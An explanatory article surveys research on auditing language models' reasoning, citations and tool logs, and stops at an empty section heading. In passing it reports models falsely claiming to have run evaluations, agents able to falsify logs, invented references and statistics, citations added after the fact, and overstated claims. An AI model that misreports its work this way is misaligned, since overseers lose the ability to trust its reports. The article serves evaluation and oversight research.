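# Checking a language model's written reasoning against its claims, sources and tool records

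## What does it mean to check a model's written reasoning?

Checking a language model's written reasoning means finding out how much of the apparent justification for its answer is sound. A large language model is a program that produces text, and many current models work through a hard question in words before they answer, trying approaches and dropping the ones that fail. A model may also look up documents and cite them, and it may work as an agent, meaning that it acts through tools such as a web search, a database or a program that runs code.

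Saying that a model's reasoning "holds up" can mean several different things, and most of the confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish them. A claim can be true even if the source cited for it is useless, and a source can fully support a claim that the model reached without using it.

### Who writes which record

A model's reasoning trace is the text in which it sets out the steps leading to its answer. Outsiders often don't see this text. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* states that the reasoning text returned by the company's Claude models is always a summary written by a different model, and that many Claude models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, under which the company withholds the raw reasoning and supplies a summary on request. A reader of a "trace" from one of these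 services is therefore reading one model's account of another model's text, and the summariser may have introduced any odd step.

A tool trace is a different kind of record, in which the software around the model logs each tool call, its inputs and its output. The model cannot run tools by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request naming a tool and its inputs, and the developer's application then runs the operation and sends the result back into the conversation. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic's own servers do this instead. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop, with an identifier that links each output to its call.

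A checker can therefore compare what a model writes with the software's log. A model can falsely claim that it ran an evaluation, but making the claim does not add an entry to the log. An agent with permission to edit the log could still falsify it. *Assay* (2026), a design for tracking evidence in AI-assisted software development, relies on this separation between the agent's account and the tool's record. It excludes the agent's account from the evidence and uses only what the tool records, which is the command that ran, the exit code that marks success or failure, and a fingerprint of the full output.

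### A reported gain of 5.8 points

Qian and Ge (2026) give an example with made-up numbers in *From Output Quality to Auditability*. An automated research agent reports that its method scores 58.1 on the test problems of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, against a baseline of 52.3, a gain of 5.8. Suppose also that the agent cites a paper for the baseline and reports running an evaluation script to get the 58.1. A casual reader would see nothing wrong, but a step-by-step audit reveals a flaw that Qian and Ge built into the example.

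A claim is one statement small enough to judge on its own. The report contains three claims: the method scores 58.1, the baseline scores 52.3, and the method improves on the baseline by 5.8. The third claim depends on the first two.

A doubtful reader might start by checking that the cited paper exists and that it gives 52.3 as the score of this baseline. Models sometimes invent references, but *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) counts these among the easier errors to spot. It is harder to spot a citation to a real paper that gives 52.3 for some other system, because somebody has to read the paper.

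Even if the paper contains the number, the model may not have taken it from there. It may have learned 52.3 during training, written it from memory, and looked for a source to cite afterwards. The sentence and its citation would look the same in either case.

The gain is subtracted correctly, but the reader still has to ask what else must hold before a difference between two scores counts as an improvement. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, call a trace valid when each step is correct under the rules of its domain and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. Where possible, they want this checked mechanically, such as by recomputing the arithmetic or running a proof checker. Otherwise, they have judges score the steps against a rubric, which they treat as weaker evidence.

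If the evaluation run happened, the tool trace should contain a call to the evaluation script, with an output that includes the 58.1. The reasoning trace cannot show whether the run happened.

To repeat the check, someone who was not there needs the log and the version of the cited paper that the agent saw. They also have to choose between reviewing the stored records and rerunning the agent, which are different tests.

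A yes to any of these questions says surprisingly little about the rest. The reasons become clearer with some definitions.

### Truth and support

A claim is true when the world is as the claim describes it. For example, the claim that the baseline system scores 52.3 is true if the system does score 52.3, whatever source anyone cites.

Evidence supports a claim if, read fairly, it gives adequate reason to accept the claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a test. A statement s passes for a source P if an ordinary hearer would agree that "According to P, s". In the paper's example, P is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes, even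 though the hearer has to work out his age from the dates. The sentence "He was 25 years old" cannot be tested on its own until someone specifies who "he" was and what time the sentence refers to.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave out factual accuracy, taking the source as given and treating its quality as a separate matter. If the paper cited for the baseline misprints a score of 53.2 as 52.3, the agent's claim of 52.3 is fully supported but false. Wallat and colleagues similarly point out that a wrong answer can have correct citations to a document that is itself mistaken.

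The reverse case is a true answer without support, which is easy to miss because the answer is right. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave language models saved logs from a simulated banking agent and asked which earlier records the agent had cited. The agent cited records by short labels, and in one condition the researchers withheld the table linking labels to records. In 28 cases, nobody could establish the answer without that table. Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, still named a source in 26 of them, and 22 of those answers matched the full record. The justified reply was that the evidence did not settle the matter, but scoring for accuracy alone would have counted the 22 correct guesses as findings.

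People often judge support by a stricter relation, entailment. One text entails another when anybody who accepts the first has to accept the second. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a separate verifier labels each step of a reasoning trace as entailed by the text it cites, contradicted by it, absent from it, or unverifiable. Keeping "contradicted" and "absent" separate is useful because a cited paper that gives the baseline as 49.0 counts against the agent's claim, while a paper that never mentions the baseline has no bearing on it.

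### Faithfulness, and why a convincing explanation may lack it

Faithfulness concerns cause. A source or a reasoning step is faithful if it actually influenced the output that it accompanies.

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difference between support and faithfulness with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model answers that it is Berlin and cites a document containing that sentence. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have already had the answer from training and then found a document that matched, which they call post-rationalisation. The output is identical in both cases and the citation supports the claim, so comparing the answer with the document cannot show which happened. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that roughly one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia.

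A passage can also influence an answer without supporting it. Similarly, Nwadike and colleagues point out that a reasoning trace can reflect exactly what the model relied on and still be wrong. If a model adds two numbers incorrectly, uses the wrong total and shows that total in its trace, the trace is faithful even though the arithmetic is wrong. Definitions of faithfulness differ. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both influenced the statement and supports it, while some earlier authors use "answer faithfulness" to mean support alone. Using the word only for influence makes it possible to describe a source that influenced an answer but does not support it.

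Much of this vocabulary comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's opinion piece *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), although the terms are older, and they trace "faithful interpretability" to work from 1985. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg objected that researchers kept conflating the two. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction about whether an offender will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case, because the judge acts on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction.

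Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood how the model worked would not need the explanation. Testing whether explanations make users better at their task does not measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, but the highlights would not show how the model decided. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who finds the agent's account of its 5.8-point gain clear and well argued has measured only its plausibility.

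Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree. Any explanation short enough to read simplifies the process it describes, so someone who looks hard enough will always find an input where the explanation and the process differ, and every method would fail a yes-or-no standard. That seems right, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both the distinction and the idea of degrees.

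### Integrity

These checks assume that the records have integrity, meaning that nobody has altered them and that each one belongs to the run, claim and source version it is attached to.

Two devices from cryptography do most of the work. A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public procedure computes from a piece of data. Changing even one character of the data gives, for all practical purposes, a different string, so anyone who kept the original hash can detect the edit. A digital signature is a string computed from the data with a secret key, and anyone holding the matching public key can confirm that the key's owner signed exactly those data. (The "signature" field that Anthropic attaches to its models' reasoning is not a signature in this sense. It holds an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which developers hand back unchanged on the next turn.)

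Checking integrity involves confirming that records belong together, as well as detecting edits. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe that a citation and a log can both be genuine and still not belong together. For example, a log line showing 58.1 might be authentic but come from last week's run of a different method. They propose a receipt, a record that uses hashes to tie the claim to the exact passage cited, the source version, and the sequence of events that produced the claim.

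They report integrity and support as separate verdicts because a receipt can be intact even when its source does not back the claim. In one test, they damaged each of 16 valid receipts in nine structural ways, such as changing a quotation or reordering events, and the verifier rejected all 144 damaged receipts. They also tested 16 unsupported claims with intact receipts, designed to get past a crude support rule that passes a claim if half its words appear in the source. All 16 passed. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) reports a similar result for evaluations of agents. Ordinary signed receipts were not enough to settle any of the 12 claims examined because they left out information the claims depended on.

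Integrity also doesn't guarantee that a record was accurate when it was written. *CATP* (2026) describes a system that signs records of what an agent had permission to do, and warns that a receipt cannot independently prove the honesty of the machine that issued it. Hu and colleagues assume that the recording software is trustworthy while the agent runs. If that software wrote 58.1 into the log without running anything, a hash would protect the invented line just as well as a real one.

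### Validated against what?

Calling an answer "validated" always means that it was validated against some standard of evidence, even if nobody has stated the standard. Qian and Ge ask auditors to write the standard down in a specification, which fixes the property under test, the evidence that counts, the relevant period and field, the available checkers, and how much remaining risk the auditor will tolerate.

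Two auditors can then disagree about the 58.1 without either having made a mistake. One accepts the log entry as sufficient evidence and passes the claim, while the other withholds approval until somebody has independently reproduced the result. Qian and Ge give the example of a scientist who cares most about reproducibility and a regulator who cares most about where the evidence came from and whether it is still current. The test from Rashkin and colleagues likewise lets the standard vary, since the hearer affirms the statement "with a chosen level of confidence". The appropriate standard also depends on the kind of claim. *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for recording the reasons behind an agent's commitments, requires causal assumptions to be declared for any claim about the effect of an intervention, so a log entry that suffices for "the method scores 58.1" would not suffice for "the method caused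 the improvement".

An auditor could validate anything by picking a lax enough standard. To address this, Qian and Ge say that auditors should declare the specification before the audit, and that benchmark developers should publish it and report how the results change under plausible alternatives. Readers can then reject the standard without disputing the verdict. Auditors can still be wrong by their own standard, for example by accepting log entries as evidence and then misreading the log.

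A claim can pass validation against a declared standard and still be false, and Qian and Ge say explicitly that their scheme does not guarantee truth. They claim even less for value judgements. If the agent adds that a gain of 5.8 points justifies the resources the method uses, an audit might show where the figures came from and whether the agent followed the agreed procedure, but it would not certify the judgement.

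## Does the cited source support the claim?

Citations are the easiest part of a model's written reasoning for an outsider to check, because the cited source is usually a public web page or paper. Much of the recent evidence on whether sources support claims comes from deep research agents, which run many web searches and then write a long report with citations. To check such a report, researchers split it into claims, match each claim to its citations, fetch the sources, find the relevant passage, and judge whether it entails the claim.

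This procedure took shape in 2023, when the scoring method FActScore broke long answers into short facts and marked each as supported or not, and the benchmark ALCE scored citations against a fixed collection of passages. Newer audits apply the same steps to live web pages or the agent's own logs, and several grade how well a source supports a claim instead of giving a pass or fail.

### From report to verdict

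In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) split a report into sentences with a parser, an ordinary program that finds the citation marks in the report's formatting. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) use a language model to break the text down further into single claims, each of which must keep any conditions attached to it.

Writers often put a single citation at the end of a paragraph, which makes it hard to match claims to citations. The parser from Onweller and colleagues applies that citation to every preceding uncited sentence in the passage. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, instead use a language model to judge by meaning which citations belong to a sentence. Some sentences carry several citations. For these, *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking scientific manuscripts, assigns each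 citation its own part of the sentence. If a sentence credits one system with a score of 95% and another with a running time of 10 milliseconds, each source has to support only the part it is cited for.

Fetching the source often fails. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, retrieved only 58.3% of the 396,670 distinct addresses in their audit, and the failures clustered on forums and question-and-answer sites that block automated visitors. Hirsch and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the documents from the agent's log, so they also judge the text the agent received. If a checker can't get the source, the accurate verdict is that the material is insufficient. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, tells its judge that a failed retrieval is not a contradiction.

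The checker then has to find the right passage. Zhan and colleagues cut documents into blocks of 15 sentences and give the judge the five best matches. In their tests, much shorter blocks lost necessary context. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) starts with a paper's abstract and uses the full text only if the abstract is inconclusive. *ScientistOne* (2026), an automated research system, checks its citations against abstracts alone, so a result that appears only in a paper's tables could look unsupported.

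The verdict can come from a trained classifier, a language model or a person. Zhan and colleagues run a classifier first and call a language model only when the classifier is less than 99% confident. On 659 claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset built on Wikipedia, the classifier was at least 99% confident on 261 and got 98.5% of those right. When its confidence was between 90% and 95%, it was right only 68% of the time. The combined system scored 94.0%, against 93.3% for the language model alone, so its main benefit is that it calls the language model less often. On a set of scientific claims, the combined system scored only 86.2%.

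The judge also needs a rule for doubtful cases. Onweller and colleagues fail a citation when the judge is uncertain, while Zhan and colleagues tell their judge to lean towards judging the claim supported. The same citation can therefore fail one audit and pass the other.

### Precision and recall for a three-sentence answer

Citation precision is the share of citations whose source supports the sentence they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of sentences that are supported by their cited sources, counting only sentences that need a citation.

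In this invented example, an agent writes three sentences about results on MATH: the baseline scores 52.3, a rival method scores 55.0, and the rival needs half as much training data. The agent has retrieved four sources, and the table shows which ones it cites for each sentence and which ones support that sentence.

| Sentence | Baseline's paper | Rival's paper | Blog post on another benchmark | Survey |
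|---|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline scores 52.3 | cited, supports | supports | | supports |
| The rival scores 55.0 | | cited, supports | cited | supports |
| The rival needs half the data | | | cited | |

Two of the answer's four citations support their sentences, so precision is 50%. Two of its three sentences have a cited source that supports them, so recall is 67%. Both measures are needed because an agent could reach perfect precision by citing one sentence correctly and leaving the rest of its report uncited.

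Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, define recall differently. They build one matrix, C, with a 1 wherever a sentence cites a source, and another, S, with a 1 wherever a source supports a sentence. Their two measures are

- citation accuracy = Σ(C × S) / ΣC
- citation thoroughness = Σ(C × S) / ΣS

where the multiplication goes cell by cell. Accuracy is the same as precision. Thoroughness here is 2/5, or 40%, because the table contains five supporting pairs and the agent cited two of them. If the agent also cited the survey for the first two sentences, thoroughness would double to 80%, although the third sentence would still have no support. A high thoroughness score can therefore reflect redundant citations, and it isn't comparable with the per-sentence recall that Hirsch and colleagues report.

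### What a program can settle exactly

Citations fail in several distinct ways, and only some parts of the diagnosis are mechanical.

| Failure | What a program can settle | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The source never existed | Whether the address responds and whether a web archive holds a copy | Whether an unarchived page once existed |
| The link is dead | Whether the address responds to this request | Whether a paywall or block hides a live page |
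| A real source has different content | Whether an exact quotation or number appears in it | Whether the passage means what the claim means |
| The source supports only a weaker claim | Very little | Whether the missing conditions matter |
| The source is of the wrong kind | Which website published it | Whether that kind of source suits the question |
| The report leaves evidence out | Which retrieved pages it doesn't cite, given a log | Whether the missing evidence would change the claim |

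The checker in *ScientistOne* compares a reported number with the cited line of an experiment log, allowing for rounding and for differences in format, such as a percentage reported as a fraction. A match does not establish which system the number belongs to.

### Invented sources and dead links

In 2023, a court in New York sanctioned a lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* whose brief contained citations that ChatGPT had made up. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how often models make up web addresses. They requested every address that ten commercial models and agents had cited, then looked up the ones that failed in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They called an address stale if the archive held a copy and hallucinated if it didn't.

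Between 5.4% and 18.5% of web addresses failed, depending on the model. The share classed as hallucinated ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. Rao and colleagues call these rates conservative lower bounds, but one error inflates them, because real pages missing from the archive are counted as hallucinated.

They also found that deep research agents invent addresses more often than models with ordinary search (10.7% against 4.8%). The deep research figure comes from only two agents, and Gemini's supplied nearly three-quarters of the addresses. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, which is lower than the average for ordinary search, so the difference may reflect Gemini's agent more than deep research in general.

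All of these models are now old, and the problem is fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave newer models a tool that tests web addresses and let them correct their own answers. The share of failing addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and the other two models also ended below 1%. The tool left 10% to 20% of addresses unclassified, mostly because of blocks, paywalls and timeouts. When the researchers opened a sample of 600 of these in a browser, 89% were live or blocked.

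### Real sources that don't support the claim

A working link can make a bad citation more convincing. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gives the example of a model that answered a question about mRNA vaccines with a roughly correct efficacy figure and the identifier of a real article, but the article was an eye study that never mentions vaccines. Across 4,863 citations from biomedical research agents, only 0.7% failed to resolve, but a language-model judge marked 15.9% of the working ones as pointing to the wrong paper. With a judge from a different model family, the figure was 10.6%, so the estimate depends partly on the choice of judge.

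Onweller and colleagues found a similar gap across 14 models and 130 research questions. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. The page supported the specific facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 100% on links, 94% on relevance and 48% on facts.

As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine. But their parser may account for some of the failures, because it tests a closing citation against every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the writer didn't mean it to cover. If models write longer uncited passages when they search more, that would also lower the scores.

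The *DeepTRACE* audit, run in August 2025, measured citation accuracy at 79% for OpenAI's GPT-5 deep research mode and 58% for Perplexity's. It also classed 97.5% of Perplexity's relevant statements as unsupported by any listed source. The two Perplexity figures are hard to reconcile unless nearly all its accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question. The judge's verdicts correlated at only 0.62 with human verdicts on a sample of 100, so small differences between systems deserve little weight.

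### Claim smoothing

A claim can also have some support but go further than the evidence allows. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. A smoothed claim draws on several pieces of evidence, some of which support it, but it leaves out the sources' hedges and conditions and is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies.

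In one example, a report claimed that a technique "fundamentally resolves" the problem of training a shared model on data that differ between institutions, while "strictly preserving" privacy. According to the evidence collected, the technique reduces both the training problem and the privacy risk but eliminates neither. Another report generalized from findings about particular image models to claim that this type of model needs far fewer parameters.

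A yes-or-no check tends to miss this, because it can stop once it finds a passage that supports the claim. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore use two agents to search all the documents that a report cites. One collects evidence for each main conclusion, and the other looks for limits, exceptions and counter-evidence. The system groups the findings by topic, and a language model scores the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A claim that scores 3 or more counts as materially misleading.

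Each of the seven systems tested materially smoothed at least 22% of its claims on every one of four sets of research questions. The two GPT-5.6 models had the lowest rates. Claude Opus 5.5's rates ranged from 45% to 54%, and Gemini Deep Research's from 85% to 93%.

These percentages depend on a subtle judgement. When two people scored 73 of the claims, they gave the same score 58% of the time and came within one point 96% of the time. One of them confirmed only 62% of the claims that the automated judge had flagged at 3 or above. The true rates could be well below the reported ones, but judging errors could explain the gap between Gemini and GPT-5.6 only if they affected one model much more than the other.

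One likely cause is that agents rarely open the pages they cite. Luna, one of the GPT-5.6 models, opened 19% of them and otherwise relied on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and instructions to match the strength of each claim to its evidence, materially smoothed claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either the documents or the instructions alone helped much less, which makes sense, since a model can't restore a condition it never saw.

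### The wrong kind of source, and evidence left out

A personal blog may be fine for a cooking question but a poor basis for medical advice, even if the answer quotes it accurately. Seo and colleagues scored whether a source suited the subject separately from whether the answer reflected the source. They put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums to ten search models and collected 761,495 citations they could evaluate. Specialists helped validate a grid that rates each type of publication for each subject area, and a language model classified the sources.

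By their scoring, 30.6% of citations distorted their source or had no basis in it, and 27.1% came from an unsuitable kind of source. Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. GPT-5 misrepresented 42.3% of what it cited but chose unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time, while Claude Haiku misrepresented 12.3% and chose unsuitable sources 30.1% of the time. An audit that checked only whether sources supported the claims would have ranked Haiku far ahead and missed that it often cited blogs. Even this grid rates types of publication, so it can't distinguish a careful blog from a careless one. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no benchmark that audits the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

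Reports also leave evidence out. Sometimes the missing evidence would have helped the claim. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test that compared each claim in a chatbot's answer first with the cited pages and then with uncited search results. A substantial share of claims had support only in pages that the answer never cited. A reader who followed the links would wrongly conclude that nothing backed them. (Whether the model used those pages is a question about faithfulness.)

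Omitting evidence against the claim is more serious. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked systems 168 debate questions and counted an answer as one-sided unless it included points both for and against. In the deep research modes, between 55% and 95% of answers were one-sided.

Zhan and colleagues measure neglected evidence more generally. They group the retrieved passages by topic, rank the groups by relevance to the question, and give each ignored group a penalty of

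size × (number of lower-ranked groups that the agent used) / rank

so an agent loses most for skipping a large, highly relevant group while using less relevant ones. The measure needs a record of what the agent retrieved, and it can't register evidence that the agent never found. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, address that gap by having their checker search the wider literature, since a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

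### Where a team of agents loses its citations

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher summarises web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Hirsch and colleagues traced errors through three open-source systems on 20 research tasks by comparing each agent's sentences with the inputs that agent had received. A sentence failed if the inputs didn't support it, if it relied on uncited input, or if the agent dropped all the citations or kept too few.

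Agents that summarised one document at a time had error rates between 0.9% and 14.9%. Error rates were much higher when agents combined documents. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 62.0% of sentences in the searcher's summaries of several documents had errors, as did 70.8% of sentences in the researcher's notes. The orchestrator had a lower rate, 30.9%, but Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports to it.

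The tracing method partly explains the 84.7% figure. It works backwards from the final report and stops at the first agent it finds that made a mistake. If the researcher invents a number and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% is better read as the share of errors that a fix at the last stage would have to address.

The type of error also varied by system. About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were unsupported content, and the rest were citation mistakes. MS-Agent's final report sometimes cited another agent's internal note instead of the original document. Most errors from TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small open model, were fabrications, typically a precise statistic attributed to a source that doesn't contain it.

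Hirsch and colleagues then told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without citations. Recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6%, but each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

### Split claims and joint support

Splitting a sentence can change what it claims. If a report states that a drug lowers blood pressure in patients over 60, a careless split yields the claim that the drug lowers blood pressure, which the source may not support. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research agents, therefore has its judge preserve every condition and qualifier when splitting a claim. Huang and colleagues instead judge whole sentences, with the full report as context, and fail a sentence if any part is doubtful. A sentence with four facts, one of them unsupported, would score 75% after splitting and zero under their rule, so results from the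 two approaches can't be compared directly.

The opposite problem is that a sound claim can fail when its support is split across sources. If the two scores behind the 5.8-point gain came from different papers, neither paper alone would support the gain. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues test each source separately, as do Onweller and colleagues, so both groups would count the two citations as errors. Hirsch and colleagues pool the passages before judging, and *Dr.Credit* judges the sources both separately and together.

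Pooling sources can also make an untested claim look supported. Singha Roy and colleagues found a report claiming that three ways of speeding up a model would together keep it fast at enormous scale. The sources showed that each one can help in some settings, but nobody had tested the combination. *CompareDR* sensibly allows the judge to combine evidence from several sources but not to supply a missing premise. Applied strictly, this rule would also prevent the judge from accepting the 5.8-point gain without evidence that the two papers' systems were tested under the same conditions.

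### What human checking costs, and how far to trust it

Full human checking takes many hours. Zhan and colleagues had two annotators check 20 complete research runs, each with about 155 actions and 286 claims. One pass through all 20 runs took 25 to 50 person-hours, or 10 to 20 seconds per action or claim. That is very fast for deciding whether a source supports a claim. Hirsch and colleagues' annotators spent about 10 minutes on each sentence. At that pace, checking the 286 claims in a single run would take nearly 48 hours.

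Even careful annotators disagree about whether a source supports a claim. In a study by Hirsch and colleagues, two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After a third person settled their disputes, the automated method matched the final label on 76% of 50 sentences. Because the method is this noisy, a difference of a few points between two systems is little evidence that one is better.

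Even experts find it hard to judge whether a source supports a claim. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check reports in their own fields and hid some claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of those claims were unsupported, so someone who rejected them all would have scored about 80%, assuming that any form of rejection counted as correct. The specialists must therefore have accepted many of the unsupported claims.

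The specialists did far better when Huang and colleagues had AI checkers challenge the existing labels with evidence and asked the specialists to decide which side had the better case. After four rounds, their accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. The resulting benchmark stores a written rationale with every label, and later checkers can challenge the label again, so a citation that counts as supported in one version may count as unsupported in the next.

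## Did the model rely on the sources and steps it shows?

A source can fully support a claim even if the model never used that source. As in the example of Germany's capital, comparing the claim with the source can't show whether the model got the answer there or from its training. Experiments on faithfulness therefore change the sources, the question or the written reasoning and run the model again. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a transcript can't show whether the model needed its reasoning to reach the answer, but a researcher can alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

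### Planting a phrase in the wrong source

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer with citations. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The original source was still available, so a model that cites what it used should have ignored the addition. The model cited the altered document for the phrase 12% of the time when the document was unrelated to the question, and 57% of the time when it was relevant but previously uncited.

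Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026 on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. When the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead.

The researchers also ran the model on the same documents without the planted words, a control that the original test lacked. In one version of the test, the words go into a document that the answer already cites for some other sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited that document 100% of the time, because the researchers had chosen documents it already cited. With them, it cited the document somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time, so that rate doesn't show that the planted words caused the citations.

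In the main version, where the control rate is zero, the model cited the document with the planted words in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. A model told to answer only from the documents might be following instructions when it cites the doctored one, since that document does contain words from the claim. The test shows that a few matching words can be enough to make a model cite a document, so the citation is poor evidence of what the model used. It doesn't show where the answer came from.

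Khan and Bhuyan then asked whether training fixes this. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents built from it by reinforcement learning that rewarded the model when a program confirmed its final answer was right. None of the three was reliably more faithful in its citations than Qwen2.5-7B, though the study could have missed an improvement smaller than about seven percentage points. One agent, R-Search, was three points worse on the web-page questions. The lack of clear improvement makes sense because the reward never depended on whether the agent cited the source it used. However, the researchers gave the agents five fixed passages instead of letting them search as they had in training, so the agents might behave differently in normal use.

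### Changing a date in the source

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test more directly whether an answer came from the sources. Their method, counterfactual value substitution, works as follows for an invented question about when a museum opened:

1. The model receives the question and five retrieved passages, and answers "1987" with a citation.
2. A program replaces 1987 with a false date, such as 2012, everywhere in the passages and their titles.
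3. The model answers the same question again from the edited passages.
4. If it now answers 2012, it relied on the passages. If it still answers 1987, it relied on memory. If it gives neither date, the researchers discard the case.

They applied this to five sizes of Qwen2.5 and to Llama-3.1-8B, using 800 questions for each model. The share of decided cases answered from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 13.3% for the largest, and was 15.7% for Llama. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, between 89% and 100% of the answers from memory still included a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages.

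The rate depends heavily on how far the researchers moved the date:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that normally relies on its sources may stop doing so when an edited passage contains an implausible date, such as a modern museum opening in the 1830s. For some of the answers counted as coming from memory, the model may therefore have used the original passage and then rejected the edited one. In 140 cases, the 14-billion-parameter model reported the false date, gave the date from memory, and noted that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these as answers from the passages. Leaving them out would raise that model's rate from 13.3% to 20%.

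Many answers may have no single origin. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value for 220 of the claims without any passages, yet it followed the edited passage for 191 of those 220. When the passages and the model's memory agree, as they usually do, both may contribute to the answer. The substitution test shows which one the model follows when they conflict.

The automatic labels are also imperfect. Three annotators judged 120 cases from the largest Qwen model, and their majority verdict matched the label in 83% of them. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the answer was labeled as coming from the passages, but the annotators thought it came from memory. An earlier version of the test changed the dates in the passages but not in their titles, so the model could still read the true date there. This mistake roughly doubled the measured rates.

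The test has been run only on fairly small open models, and it works only on answers that contain a suitable number. About 70% of answers in the main dataset did, compared with about 20% in two others. The rate rose with model size within the Qwen family, but nobody knows whether it keeps rising in today's largest models.

### Can anyone spot an answer from memory without editing the sources?

Abbas and colleagues gave the claims and the edited passages to a classifier trained to judge entailment. For each of the six models, the classifier did no better than chance at distinguishing answers based on the passages from answers based on memory. Three other entailment classifiers also failed.

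The researchers correctly conclude that checking support can't detect this problem, but their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks. They had edited the passages to remove the date the model remembered. A competent entailment checker should have detected the mismatch between 2012 in the passage and 1987 in the answer, so this failure mostly shows that the classifiers were bad at detecting changed numbers. The better argument is that in ordinary use nobody edits the passages, so the source agrees with the model's memory and even a perfect entailment checker would find no mismatch.

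The researchers had more success comparing the model's probability of producing the disputed value with and without the passages. If the passages barely change that probability, the model probably knew the answer already. This method averaged 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. But it only detects whether the model already knew the answer, and a model often follows the passages even when it knows the answer.

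The method isn't accurate enough to use as a warning label unless failing to flag an answer the model gave from memory is worse than wrongly flagging a sound citation. If it is c times as bad, flagging does more good than harm only when the share of flags that are right exceeds 1/(1 + c). If the two errors are equally bad, more than half the flags must be right, and the best the researchers achieved was 45%. If a missed case is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%, and flagging helps on some models.

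### Removing or blanking the evidence

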